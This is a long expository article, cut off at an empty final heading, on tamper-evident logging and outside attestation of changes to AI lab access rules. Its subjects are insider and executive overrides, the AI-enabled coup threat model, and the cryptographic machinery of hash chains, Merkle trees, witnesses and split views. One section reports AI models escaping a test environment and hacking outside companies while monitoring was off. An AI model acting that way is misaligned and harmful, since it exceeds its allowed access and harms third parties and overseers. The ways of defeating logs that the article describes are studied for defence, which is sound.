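# Tamper-evident records and third-party attestation of changes to AI lab access policies

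## Access rules at an AI lab and who can loosen them

An access policy is a written set of rules, enforced in software, about who may use which of an organisation's internal systems, models or data, and with whose approval. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, keep such rules because they hold things that thieves want and that careless staff could damage. Senior managers usually control the procedure for changing the rules, so they can loosen the limits on their own access.

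Two techniques could make a change to a lab's access rules visible to people who do not take orders from management. A tamper-evident record is a log in which altering an old entry leaves signs. Third-party attestation is a signed statement by an outside auditor or assessor about a company's controls. Neither stops an executive from changing the rules. Their usefulness depends on which changes are logged and what the log's readers can do about them.

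### What a lab guards

The most valuable asset is the model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer cannot monitor it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore built a stricter tier of security around its model weights in May 2025, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

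An insider can also do harm without stealing anything. Someone who can edit the training code or data can change how the next model behaves. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) borrow information security's distinction between confidentiality (keeping something secret) and integrity (keeping it free of unauthorised changes), and argue that government and industry neglect integrity. They count insiders among the four main kinds of attacker, along with nation-states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents.

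Access rules also cover models that the public has not seen. Staff use new models for months before release, and some use "helpful-only" versions, which have few safety guardrails (Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025). Researchers need these versions to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Finally, the rules cover monitoring settings, which determine which sessions the company records, which filters run, and who gets the alerts. Someone who can weaken these settings can misuse everything else the rules cover with less chance of being noticed.

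### How the rules work

An AI lab sets out its access rules in a policy written in ordinary prose. To apply the policy, the lab assigns employees to roles and groups and gives each group rights, ideally only those the work requires. The access-control software also requires someone's approval for sensitive actions. The administrators who run this software can add people to groups and edit the approval rules, so in practice they can give almost any right to anyone.

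The best-known approval rule is two-person approval, which requires two authorised people to consent to an action. Anthropic described the idea in *Frontier Model Security* (2023). Under this rule, nobody has standing access to the critical systems, and an employee who needs access asks a coworker for it for a limited period and gives a business reason. By 2025 Anthropic had automated this for model weights. The employee authenticates with a physical security key and types a justification, a second person authorises the request in real time, and the permission expires automatically. For the code behind its security infrastructure, Anthropic requires cryptographically signed changes, gives designated teams ownership of critical parts, and adds extra reviews for some changes.

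OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes similar protection for unreleased weights, with multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. It is vaguer about people who reach a model through an interface, where the "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged". Provisioning means giving somebody a right, which is the kind of event that matters here, and the word "may" does not commit OpenAI to recording it.

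Most large systems also have emergency access, which lets engineers skip the normal approvals to make urgent repairs, subject to later review. If a training cluster fails at three in the morning and the second approver is asleep, an engineer can use the emergency account to fix the fault and explain it the next day. This exception to the policy is deliberate, and its safety depends on the review.

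A permission change is any change to these rules, or to the rights that one person or program holds under them. A loosening is a permission change that lets more people in, removes an approval or reduces monitoring. An executive override is a change or exception that senior management orders, either outside the normal procedure or by rewriting that procedure.

An invented lab will make this concrete. Its policy contains the rule "two people from different teams must approve any export of model weights", and the person who wants the export may count as one of the two. In the access software the rule takes up three lines:

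```
action: export_model_weights
approvals_required: 2
approvers_from_different_teams: true
```

If the chief executive has the rule changed to "one person", the edit replaces the 2 with a 1 and deletes the last line. Any authorised person can then send the weights out of the secure environment alone.

### Breaking a rule and rewriting it

To get those weights, an outsider has to steal credentials or find a flaw in the software, and an ordinary employee has to exceed their access rights or trick a colleague into approving the access. Both break the rules, and security teams build their alarms to detect the resulting mismatch between what the policy allows and what happened.

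Once the chief executive lowers the number of approvals required for an export from two to one, an export with one approval is authorised, and an alarm that looks for violations will not detect it. The only unusual event is the earlier change to the rule.

Labs did not design their published security standards mainly to guard against an executive who can request access to model weights. Anthropic's 2025 standard sorts insiders by their access to systems that process weights. "Basic" insiders have none, while "sophisticated" insiders, such as this executive, have persistent access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders. It declared sophisticated insiders out of scope for the tier that the standard covers, but committed to stronger protections at higher tiers.

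An executive has at least four ways to get the looser rule.

| Route | At the invented lab | What the written policy says afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the policy | The chief executive signs a new version, and engineers update the software to match | One approver |
| Grant an exception | Exports for one named project need a single approver "until further notice" | Two approvers |
| Change a system setting | An engineer edits the 2 to a 1, and nobody touches the document | Two approvers |
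| Replace or instruct the administrator | The chief executive tells the administrator to run the export, or gives the job to someone who will | Two approvers |

A loosened rule is easiest to see when the lab amends a public document. Labs have amended their public safety policies in ways that critics disliked, and these changes are well documented. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of a standard that Anthropic activated days later. A larger rewrite followed on February 24, 2026. The first version had committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the think tank GovAI. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer pauses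 alone, less careful rivals may set the pace. One critic objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests entirely on trust because the company can change it at any time.

Those amendments changed safety commitments, not anyone's system access. But because they were published, outsiders could compare the versions and argue about the difference, and Anthropic had to give a reason for the changes.

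At OpenAI, executive leadership is among those who may propose changes to the governance framework. Material changes go to a board committee, and OpenAI publishes a changelog with its justifications within 30 days. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can also approve or reject an internal safety group's recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. But the changelog covers only the text of the governance framework, which mentions "multi-party approval" without giving a number of approvers or a list of teams. A company could therefore loosen the access controls in its software considerably without making anything in the public document false.

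Exceptions are common even where no executive wants anything improper. Anthropic's 2025 list of what it still had to improve began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses". Such a backlog is probably normal for a programme with more than 100 security controls, but it makes an executive's exception harder to notice.

The fourth route is the hardest to catch because it may not involve changing any rules. If the chief executive moves two people who will do as they are told into the approving roles, every later export will carry valid approvals from two teams. A log of permission changes would contain two routine entries about staff joining a group, and a reader would have to know who those people are to notice a problem.

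### Why exclusive access at the top could be dangerous

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most detailed case for worrying about executives in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They observe that anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many other people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plan. AI that outperforms human experts at weapons design, cyberattack and strategy would make much of that cooperation unnecessary.

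As models become more dangerous, labs will restrict who can use them, and for good reasons. Those restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. Employees would find that hard to prevent. Once AI systems also do the research, a handful of leaders might be the only humans with access to the best models, and they could hide how capable those models are. They could also train the next generation to be secretly loyal to them, and those models might later be used in government or the military. In April 2025 the three authors said that all this depends on capabilities far beyond those of the time.

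Their remedies overlap heavily with the subject here. Security should hold against "even the most senior insiders". To that end Forethought proposes that labs:

- let people reach guardrail-free models only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or only with several people's permission;
- divide development among different teams and have several people review all the code;
- take a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training, keep copies of it in several safe places, and check regularly that it still matches.

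It also recommends that labs share information about capabilities, about who uses AI, for what and with how much computing power, and about their safeguards against coups. Where publication would be risky, labs should still give the information to a good number of employees, to officials, to legislators from all major parties and to independent experts.

One objection is that a leader bent on power would remove the safeguards first. The paper grants that this could happen but gives three replies. A leader cannot remove some safeguards alone, such as contract terms with a government. Safeguards that barely slow work are harder to scrap, because the productivity excuse is weaker. And many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would never set out to create one.

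The last reply is a plausible guess about psychology, but it has no data behind it. Another reply is that other powerful actors could band together to keep a safeguard in place. This assumes they would find out that somebody is removing it, which a record of permission changes would let them do. The record would not help if the chief executive had unrestricted access from the first day, because there would be no change to record. Somebody therefore has to list the initial access rights as well as log later changes.

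### What labs have said about their own insiders

Anthropic has come closest to accepting the argument. In its 2026 policy, it recommends that once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This will likely require restrictions or monitoring that apply to staff "up to and including the company’s CEO". However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally.

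Anthropic's own plan is narrower. It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The schedule is tight because the company thinks automated research is plausible as soon as early 2027. OpenAI's framework deals with insider threats through screening, training, internal monitoring for anomalies and sandboxes (sealed computing environments) for running models. Its short section on insiders has no separate rules for executives.

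Events in 2026 showed how far a lab's internal practice can differ from its public product. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in that test, and Anthropic said Claude models had run without the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This monitoring covers what models do, but a manager's decision to switch it off for one project is a different kind of event and needs its own record.

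### Innocent reasons to loosen a rule

OpenAI ran that test with fewer safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. This was a respectable motive, because testers learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to attack anything. Although OpenAI loosened the safeguards for safety research, the test ended in a break-in.

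A lab may also loosen its access rules for more ordinary reasons, such as to save time or deal with an outage. Every approval takes somebody's time, and Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes so that the extra checks don't slow its engineers much. At the invented lab, the chief executive may have asked for the single approver because the company is moving to a new data centre, the move requires forty exports in a week, and one of the two teams works eight time zones away.

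Most loosenings in an honest log will be harmless, and the entry "2 changed to 1" looks the same whether someone wanted to move a data centre or commit a theft. A useful entry would also have to include the stated reason, the name of the person who asked, the scope and an end date. The reason could still be false, but it would be a specific claim that others can check, because somebody will know if no data centre is moving.

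### Prevention, detection and deterrence

A control can prevent an act by stopping it, detect it by letting somebody learn of it, or deter it by making a person expect that others would find out and punish him. Two-person approval prevents an employee from exporting weights alone. It does little to stop a chief executive who can have the rule rewritten, which leaves only detection and any deterrence that follows from it.

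Detection has four conditions. The change has to enter a record. The record has to survive, including against the people who would like it gone, which is where cryptographic logs come in. Somebody competent has to read it. And somebody able to act, perhaps a board or a regulator, has to do so in time. If $p_1$ is the chance that the first condition holds, and $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ are the chances that each later one holds given those before it, then the chance that a loosening meets an effective response is

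$$p = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4.$$

With invented figures, $p$ is about 0.41 if all four factors are 0.8, and about 0.17 if the first three are 0.95 and the last is 0.2. A nearly perfect log therefore adds little at a company where nobody can overrule the chief executive.

In the crudest model of deterrence, an executive holds back if $p \times c > b$, where $p$ is the probability of an effective response, $c$ is his loss from that response, and $b$ is his gain from loosening the rules. Deterrence depends on his own estimate of $p$, so an audit he doesn't know about can't deter him, though it may still detect the change. A worse problem is that $c$ is small in the coup scenario, where the executive expects to end up beyond the reach of courts and boards and has little to fear from a response that comes too late. Deterrence works better on executives who want something smaller, such as a private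 copy of a model or a quicker launch, and expect to go on living under the law.

How soon someone must notice a loosened rule depends on the act it permits. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, so that a theft would take long enough for somebody to notice. As an illustration, a two-terabyte file takes about 44 hours to pass through a connection capped at 100 megabits per second. At the invented lab, a reader who sees the changed rule on the same day could still interrupt the export, while an auditor who arrives next spring could only establish that it happened. The chief executive could also have the speed limit raised, but that second loosening would need its own entry in the log.

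## How an append-only log exposes altered records

At the invented lab, the access software writes a line to a database whenever somebody edits a rule. One line records that the number of approvals required to export weights fell from two to one, along with the date, the chief executive's name and the reason he gave. He can later ask the person who runs the database to delete that line.

An ordinary audit log offers little protection against tampering. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven tools that record AI agents' actions and found that none had a cryptographic way to show whether a stored record had changed. Such tools keep their records in conventional databases, where an administrator can alter or delete one without detection. An access log has the same weakness if its administrator can write to it and takes orders from the person it incriminates.

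An administrator can still edit an append-only log, but the log links its entries so that any edit conflicts with a short number that someone else already holds.

### From a single hash to a chain

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that the function be easy to compute and that nobody be able to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs that give the same output. As long as nobody can find a collision, a person who has kept only the 32 bytes can check years later whether a file is the one they saw.

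Hashing each log entry on its own achieves little, because an administrator who edits an entry can also replace its hash. A hash chain feeds each hash into the next. If $d_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end, then

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i),$$

where $c_0$ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. After eight entries, $c_8$ depends on the text of all eight and on their order. Suppose entry 6 is the loosened export rule. If the administrator changes one character of it, $c_6$ comes out differently, and so do $c_7$ and $c_8$. Anyone who wrote down the old $c_8$ can see that something has changed.

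A forger who changes entry 6 must find a collision in $H$ to keep the old $c_8$, as Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*. If two different lists of eight entries end in the same $c_8$, tracing them back from the end must reach a step where different inputs to $H$ give the same output, and those two inputs are a collision.

Haber and Stornetta wanted to prove dates, such as when an inventor first wrote down an idea. A paper notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages does this fairly well. Their first digital version was a service that keeps a dated copy of every document, but the service could conspire with a customer to certify a false date. So they had the service include details of the previous request, including its hash, in each new certificate. To back-date a document, the service would have to change certificates that other customers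 already had. The equivalent fraud at the invented lab would be to add an entry in October that is dated June and shows the board approving the single approver.

A log in which each entry stores the hash of the one before has two drawbacks. First, it doesn't expose a change to the newest entry, because no later entry stores that entry's hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with such a log of 10,000 simulated AI agent actions at ten positions. The chain exposed the edit at nine of them and missed it at the last entry. Second, proving that an early entry belongs to a long chain takes a lot of data. For entry 6 in a chain of a million, the log's keeper has to hand over material from every entry after it.

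### Eight permission changes in a tree

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) dealt with the chain's length by replacing the chain with a tree, a structure the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had earlier used for directories of encryption keys. In a Merkle tree, the leaves are the hashes of the entries. The software hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains.

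The formulas below follow Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates. For a leaf and for a node with two children, they are

$$h_i = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, d_i), \qquad h_{\text{node}} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}}).$$

The extra byte at the front distinguishes the hash of a log entry from the hash of two joined hashes. Without it, someone could join $h_1$ and $h_2$, present the result as a log entry, and so produce a shorter list with the same root.

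Suppose the lab's log holds these eight permission changes:

| Entry | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | A contractor joins the data-labelling group |
| 2 | An engineer leaves the training-cluster group |
| 3 | A new employee gets read access to test results |
| 4 | An emergency account opens for 12 hours |
| 5 | A researcher gets a helpful-only model for 30 days |
| 6 | Weight exports: approvals 2 changed to 1, different-teams condition removed |
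| 7 | An administrator moves to another group |
| 8 | The researcher in entry 5 loses access early |

They form the following tree, in which $h_{56}$ is the hash of $h_5$ and $h_6$ together, and so on:

```
                      root
                /              \
          h1234 *               h5678
         /      \              /      \
      h12        h34        h56        h78 *
     /   \      /   \      /   \      /   \
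    h1   h2    h3   h4   h5 *  h6    h7   h8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 6 it consists of the three hashes with asterisks, $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. An auditor who has the text of entry 6 and trusts the root does four small calculations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_6 &= H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, d_6) \\
h_{56} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_5 \,\|\, h_6) \\
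h_{5678} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}) \\
\text{root} &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})
\end{aligned}
$$

If the last line matches the root she trusts, entry 6 was in the log with exactly that text. The lab can prove this without showing her the other seven entries, so she does not learn from them who has access to what.

If the chief executive has entry 6 edited to read "approvals 2, unchanged", $h_6$ changes, and so does every hash on the path from it to the root. The old three hashes no longer lead from the edited entry to the old root, and finding others that do would require a hash collision. Deleting the entry also changes the root, because entries 7 and 8 each move up a place and only seven leaves remain. Adding a harmless eighth entry restores the count, but the root still differs from the old one.

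An engineer who saved a copy of entry 6, its three hashes (96 bytes total) and a root the lab had signed could show a board member that the entry once existed, even after the lab had deleted it. The hashes cannot restore the text of a deleted entry.

### Checkpoints and the consistency proof

This depends on the auditor having a root that the lab cannot later disown. The lab therefore issues checkpoints, which are short signed statements giving the number of entries in the log and the root at that moment. Each checkpoint also covers the newest entry, which closes the gap that Bindschaedler and colleagues found at the end of a chain.

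A log keeps growing, so each checkpoint has a different root, and the auditor needs to know that the lab has only added entries between checkpoints. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) solves this with a design called a history tree. The lab's software supplies a consistency proof, a few hashes from which the auditor can rebuild both the old and new roots.

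Say the lab issued one checkpoint just after entry 6 and another after entry 8. The proof consists of $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$, and the auditor computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{root}_6 &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{56}) \\
\text{root}_8 &= H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}))
\end{aligned}
$$

The same $h_{56}$ appears in both lines. If somebody altered entry 6 between the two checkpoints, the $h_{56}$ that fits the first root will not fit the second, and the lab cannot produce a proof that satisfies both. The lab signed both checkpoints, so it cannot plausibly blame a forger unless it admits that it lost control of its key.

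Both kinds of proof grow slowly as the log gets longer. An inclusion proof for a log of $n$ entries needs at most $\log_2 n$ hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size at 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 bytes |

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on a log of the last size. Its proofs averaged about 3 kilobytes, more than the minimum partly because every node also carried searchable labels. With a hash chain, the proof for a randomly chosen event would have averaged 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes.

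A log can mark each entry that meets a fixed test, such as "the number of approvals went down", and mark a node whenever either of its children has the mark. The hashes also cover the marks. An auditor who asks for every marked entry in the example gets entry 6 and the same three hashes as before, each labelled "no match below". She can then tell that the answer includes every marked entry. The lab could still have failed to mark an entry, so she also has to pull some entries and apply the test herself.

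Crosby and Wallach insist that "tamper-evidence requires auditing". If the keeper knows that nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint, it can falsify everything that only this checkpoint covers. Auditors can check at random and still almost certainly catch somebody who tampers regularly, but every checkpoint must have some chance of being checked. A chief executive who falsifies a single entry once is much more likely to escape random checks, which is a reason to check every checkpoint. Each proof is only a few hundred bytes, so this takes very little effort.

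### Destroying old keys

A signature's reliability depends on how well the key is protected. Someone who obtains the lab's signing key today could sign a false version of last year's log and backdate it. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* addressed a closely related problem, in which an attacker may later take over a machine that now keeps an accurate log.

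In their scheme, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with a shared secret key, $A_0$. For each entry $j$, the logging machine extends a hash chain to get $Y_j$, and computes a tag from it that nobody can produce without the current key. It then hashes the key to get the next one, and overwrites the old:

$$Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j).$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, the technical name for such a tag. An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds $A_{101}$ and can forge later entries, but he cannot reverse the hash to compute $A_6$, so he cannot re-tag an edited entry 6. This protection of earlier entries is called forward security. The trusted machine still has $A_0$, from which it can derive every key and check every tag.

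A lab could get the same protection for signed checkpoints by making a new key pair for each day, publishing all the public keys in advance, and destroying each day's private key at midnight. Outsiders could then check signatures without holding any secret.

Cutting off the end of a log is a subtler attack, because the remaining entries are genuine. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) that one earlier system stored its tags in readable form next to the entries. An intruder could delete the most recent entries, restore an older tag as the current one, and leave a shorter log that passed every check. Their system, Nitro, encrypts the stored tags, so the intruder has no old tag to restore.

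Forward security protects a log better against an intruder than against the lab's own chief executive. It assumes that the machine was uncompromised until some moment, and that the attacker does not control whoever holds $A_0$. If the lab's security team holds it, the chief executive can order the team to hand it over, then have every later key recomputed and the whole log re-tagged. Outsiders also cannot verify that the lab destroyed a key without keeping a copy. Crosby and Wallach instead assumed that the log's keeper might be dishonest from the first entry. This is the right assumption when the keeper works for the person whose decisions the log records.

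One remedy is to let another company hold the signing key. Amazon's CloudTrail service, which records administrative actions in a customer's cloud account, issues signed digest files that expose later changes to the logs. The customer has to trust Amazon, but a lab's chief executive does not control Amazon's signing key.

### Write-once storage

No cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting a file, as Schneier and Kelsey admit. To prevent deletion, they recommend media that can be written to but not erased, such as a recordable CD, a write-once disk or a paper printout. They cite the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not wipe the log.

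Write-once storage preserves the text, whereas a Merkle tree only reveals that text is missing. But this protection is physical, so it depends on the device and on whoever has access to it. An administrator can lose a disk, or write a new one that omits entries and label it as the original. Crosby and Wallach noted that the security of commercial write-only appliances in 2009 depended on their correct operation.

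The two methods combine well. In a history tree, the hash of a completed branch never changes, so the software can write entries and hashes to a write-once disk in order as it produces them. The disk preserves the text of entry 6, and a checkpoint held elsewhere shows whether the disk is the original.

Zhao and colleagues object to hardware methods because they are slow. Some of these systems write every event to non-rewritable storage before the computer can continue, which slows a busy machine badly and requires special equipment. The delay matters little for permission changes, because an employee who has just waited for a colleague's approval will not notice another fraction of a second.

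### What logging costs

Researchers have measured tamper-evident logs under very different loads:

| Source | Test set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach | One core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor, 4 GB of memory; 80 million server-log events | 1,750 events a second, each with a signed checkpoint |
| Kao | One thread on a 16-core, 3.0 GHz server; up to a million synthetic events | 28.4 microseconds per signed event |
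| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Apple M-series computer, 16 GB of memory; 10,000 synthetic agent actions, 30 runs | Median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | 314 machines in ten regions sending records of agent runs | No records lost, but at most 61.6 requests a second |
| Zhao and colleagues | Virtual machine with 36 processor cores, 300 GB of memory; seven stress tests, 30 runs each | 0 to 2.2 per cent of log data lost |

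Signing took 83 per cent of the processor time in the oldest of these tests. Moving the signatures to other hardware raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, the unprotected log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and protection roughly doubled both. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the software closes and signs a batch after every hundredth event.

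A log of permission changes needs far less capacity than this. Suppose the invented lab has 1,000 employees, each of whom requests temporary access five times a day, and the log records every grant and every expiry separately. That makes 10,000 entries a day, or about one every nine seconds. Even the slowest system in the table could record a day's entries in under three minutes. The expense is in connecting every access system to the log and paying people to read it, so a lab could not reasonably cite computing cost as its reason for not keeping one.

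Speed matters more when logging happens in the operating system. If an administrator bypasses the access software and copies the weights directly from the machine, a record of permission changes will not show it, but a record of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, might. Computers generate so many system calls that loggers can become overloaded and drop some. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, QuickLog2, the strongest earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31 and 98 per cent of its data, while eAudit, a logger without tamper protection, lost at most 5 per cent. When the researchers added cryptographic tags to eAudit without redesigning it, its losses rose to between 10 and 52 per cent. Nitro, which uses the same kind of tags but gives each processor core its own key and moves data less often, lost less than the unprotected eAudit.

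These loads were deliberately extreme, far beyond what most servers ever handle. Still, a lab that adds tamper-evidence to an existing logger could end up with a log that nobody can secretly alter but that has large gaps.

### What the mathematics cannot prove

Every guarantee so far assumes that nobody can find collisions in the hash function, but that can change within the lifetime of a record. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, for which researchers have since produced collisions. Bayer and colleagues worked out how to renew a time-stamp by stamping the document and its old certificate together under a stronger function before the old one fails. Stamping only the certificate, as Haber and Stornetta had first suggested, could let a forger who can find collisions later attach a different document to it. So a lab would have to hash its whole log again with the new function, entries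 included, while people can still trust the old checkpoints.

More fundamentally, the proofs cover only what happened to a record after the lab committed it. If the chief executive writes "data-centre move" as his reason and no data centre is moving, the tree will preserve the lie. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that in his own system, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. The proofs also don't cover changes that never reached the log, so the lab needs separate ways to make sure every change is logged.

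Finally, a keeper who holds every copy of the log and its checkpoints can replace them with an altered version. In the example, the administrator edits entry 6, recomputes the four hashes on its path and signs a new checkpoint. If he deletes an entry, he rebuilds the whole tree. On 2009 hardware, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could insert 38,000 events a second without signing, so it could rebuild a log of a million entries in less than half a minute. Every inclusion proof in the new log works, and so does every consistency proof between the new checkpoints.

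Haber and Stornetta wrote in 1991 that the only remaining way to commit fraud was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a version of this attack by creating a second, internally valid history at ten different points in a log. They detected none of the ten using the chain and tree alone, but detected all of them when they had first posted the original roots to a public blockchain.

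The rewritten log can therefore conflict only with a checkpoint held outside the lab. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's scheme since 1995 and was still printing its current hash in the *New York Times* in 2018, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). To hide changes to a log that Surety had stamped, an executive would have to alter or remove the copies of the newspaper in every library that keeps it.

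## Outside copies of the log and the people who read it

A printed newspaper is a good place to publish a checkpoint because every reader gets the same edition. A lab that sends its checkpoints privately can send different ones to different readers.

Suppose the chief executive of the invented lab wants his engineers to work under the single-approver rule while the board's auditor believes the old rule still applies. The administrator keeps two logs with the same first five entries. Entry 6 in the engineers' log records that the number of approvals required for weight exports fell from two to one, while entry 6 in the auditor's log records a contractor's move to another group. After that, the administrator only adds entries to each log, so every inclusion and consistency proof a reader receives is valid for the log that reader sees.

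This is a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log's operator could use one to defeat their auditing methods, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The operator can never merge the two logs again, because no consistency proof connects a checkpoint from one with a later checkpoint from the other. The deception therefore lasts only until readers of the two logs compare checkpoints.

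### Comparing checkpoints

The lab could post every checkpoint somewhere it does not control, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain. The lab's own website would not be enough, because a web server can send different pages to different visitors.

Readers can also compare checkpoints among themselves, which engineers call gossip. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, proposed ways for web browsers to do this, and named privacy, efficiency and ease of deployment as the obstacles. Privacy is an obstacle because a browser that reports which certificates it has seen also reveals which sites its user has visited. Google's Chrome uses a centralised version. From Chrome 90 on, the browser sent Google a sample of the signed promises it had received from logs if the user had turned on enhanced protection. DeBlasio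 (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to include everyone who had not opted out of the basic protection.

A lab's log would have perhaps a dozen outside readers, who could compare checkpoints by telephone. But they would have to repeat the comparison for each new checkpoint, and a reader who acts on a checkpoint before the next call may already have been deceived.

### Witnesses and quorums

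Witnesses compare checkpoints before anybody relies on them. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains the procedure. The log's operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, with a consistency proof from the last one the witness signed. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new checkpoint and stores it. If the operator later submits a checkpoint from a conflicting log, the proof fails and the witness refuses to sign. Readers ignore any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures.

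A witness learns very little. The sample checkpoint in the specification *tlog cosignature* contains only the log's name, the entry count, the root hash and signatures.

One witness might be corrupt, so a careful reader requires signatures from at least $k$ of $n$ named witnesses. To maintain a split view, the lab needs two conflicting checkpoints with $k$ signatures each, or $2k$ signatures in total. If every witness signed only once, there would be at most $n$. The number of witnesses that signed both is therefore at least

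$$2k - n.$$

An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints, so the lab has to bribe, coerce or hack every witness whose signature it needs on both. A higher threshold $k$ raises the number of witnesses it has to corrupt, but also makes the log easier to halt. If $n-k+1$ of the $n$ witnesses refuse or are unable to sign, no new checkpoint can reach $k$ signatures.

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Refusals that halt the log |
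|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 8 |
| 11 of 15 | 7 | 5 |

One proposal for a log run by Sigsum, a project that logs digital signatures, required signatures from eight of 15 witnesses. On the project's mailing list, Niels Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one witness could create two versions of the log, show each to seven honest witnesses, and have the corrupt one sign both. He still thought the rule was a reasonable start, because the 15 witnesses were identical devices and the most likely attack, a malicious software update, could compromise all of them as easily as one.

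In another message, Möller asked what threshold tolerates dishonest witnesses that may either sign everything or sign nothing. The honest witnesses must be able to reach $k$ signatures without them, and $k$ must be high enough that the dishonest ones cannot help two conflicting versions of the log both reach it. Both conditions can hold only if $k$ is more than two-thirds of $n$. A threshold of four of five therefore tolerates one dishonest witness of either kind, while three of five tolerates none that will sign both versions. With fewer than four witnesses, all of them have to be honest.

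The arithmetic depends on all readers using the same list of witnesses and the same threshold. If the auditor trusts one witness and a regulator trusts another, the lab can give each witness a different version of the log without corrupting either. In the draft internet standard *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) therefore advise anyone who reads a log to check the checkpoints of every witness that any user trusts.

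The formula also assumes that witnesses are independent, which they may not be. The 15 devices in Möller's example are ArmoredWitnesses, which volunteers around the world keep plugged in. Transparency.dev acknowledges that one team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network, and wants more organisations to run their own. Five witnesses that all depend on contracts with the invented lab would be a similarly weak quorum, whatever the threshold.

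### Signing a log and reading it

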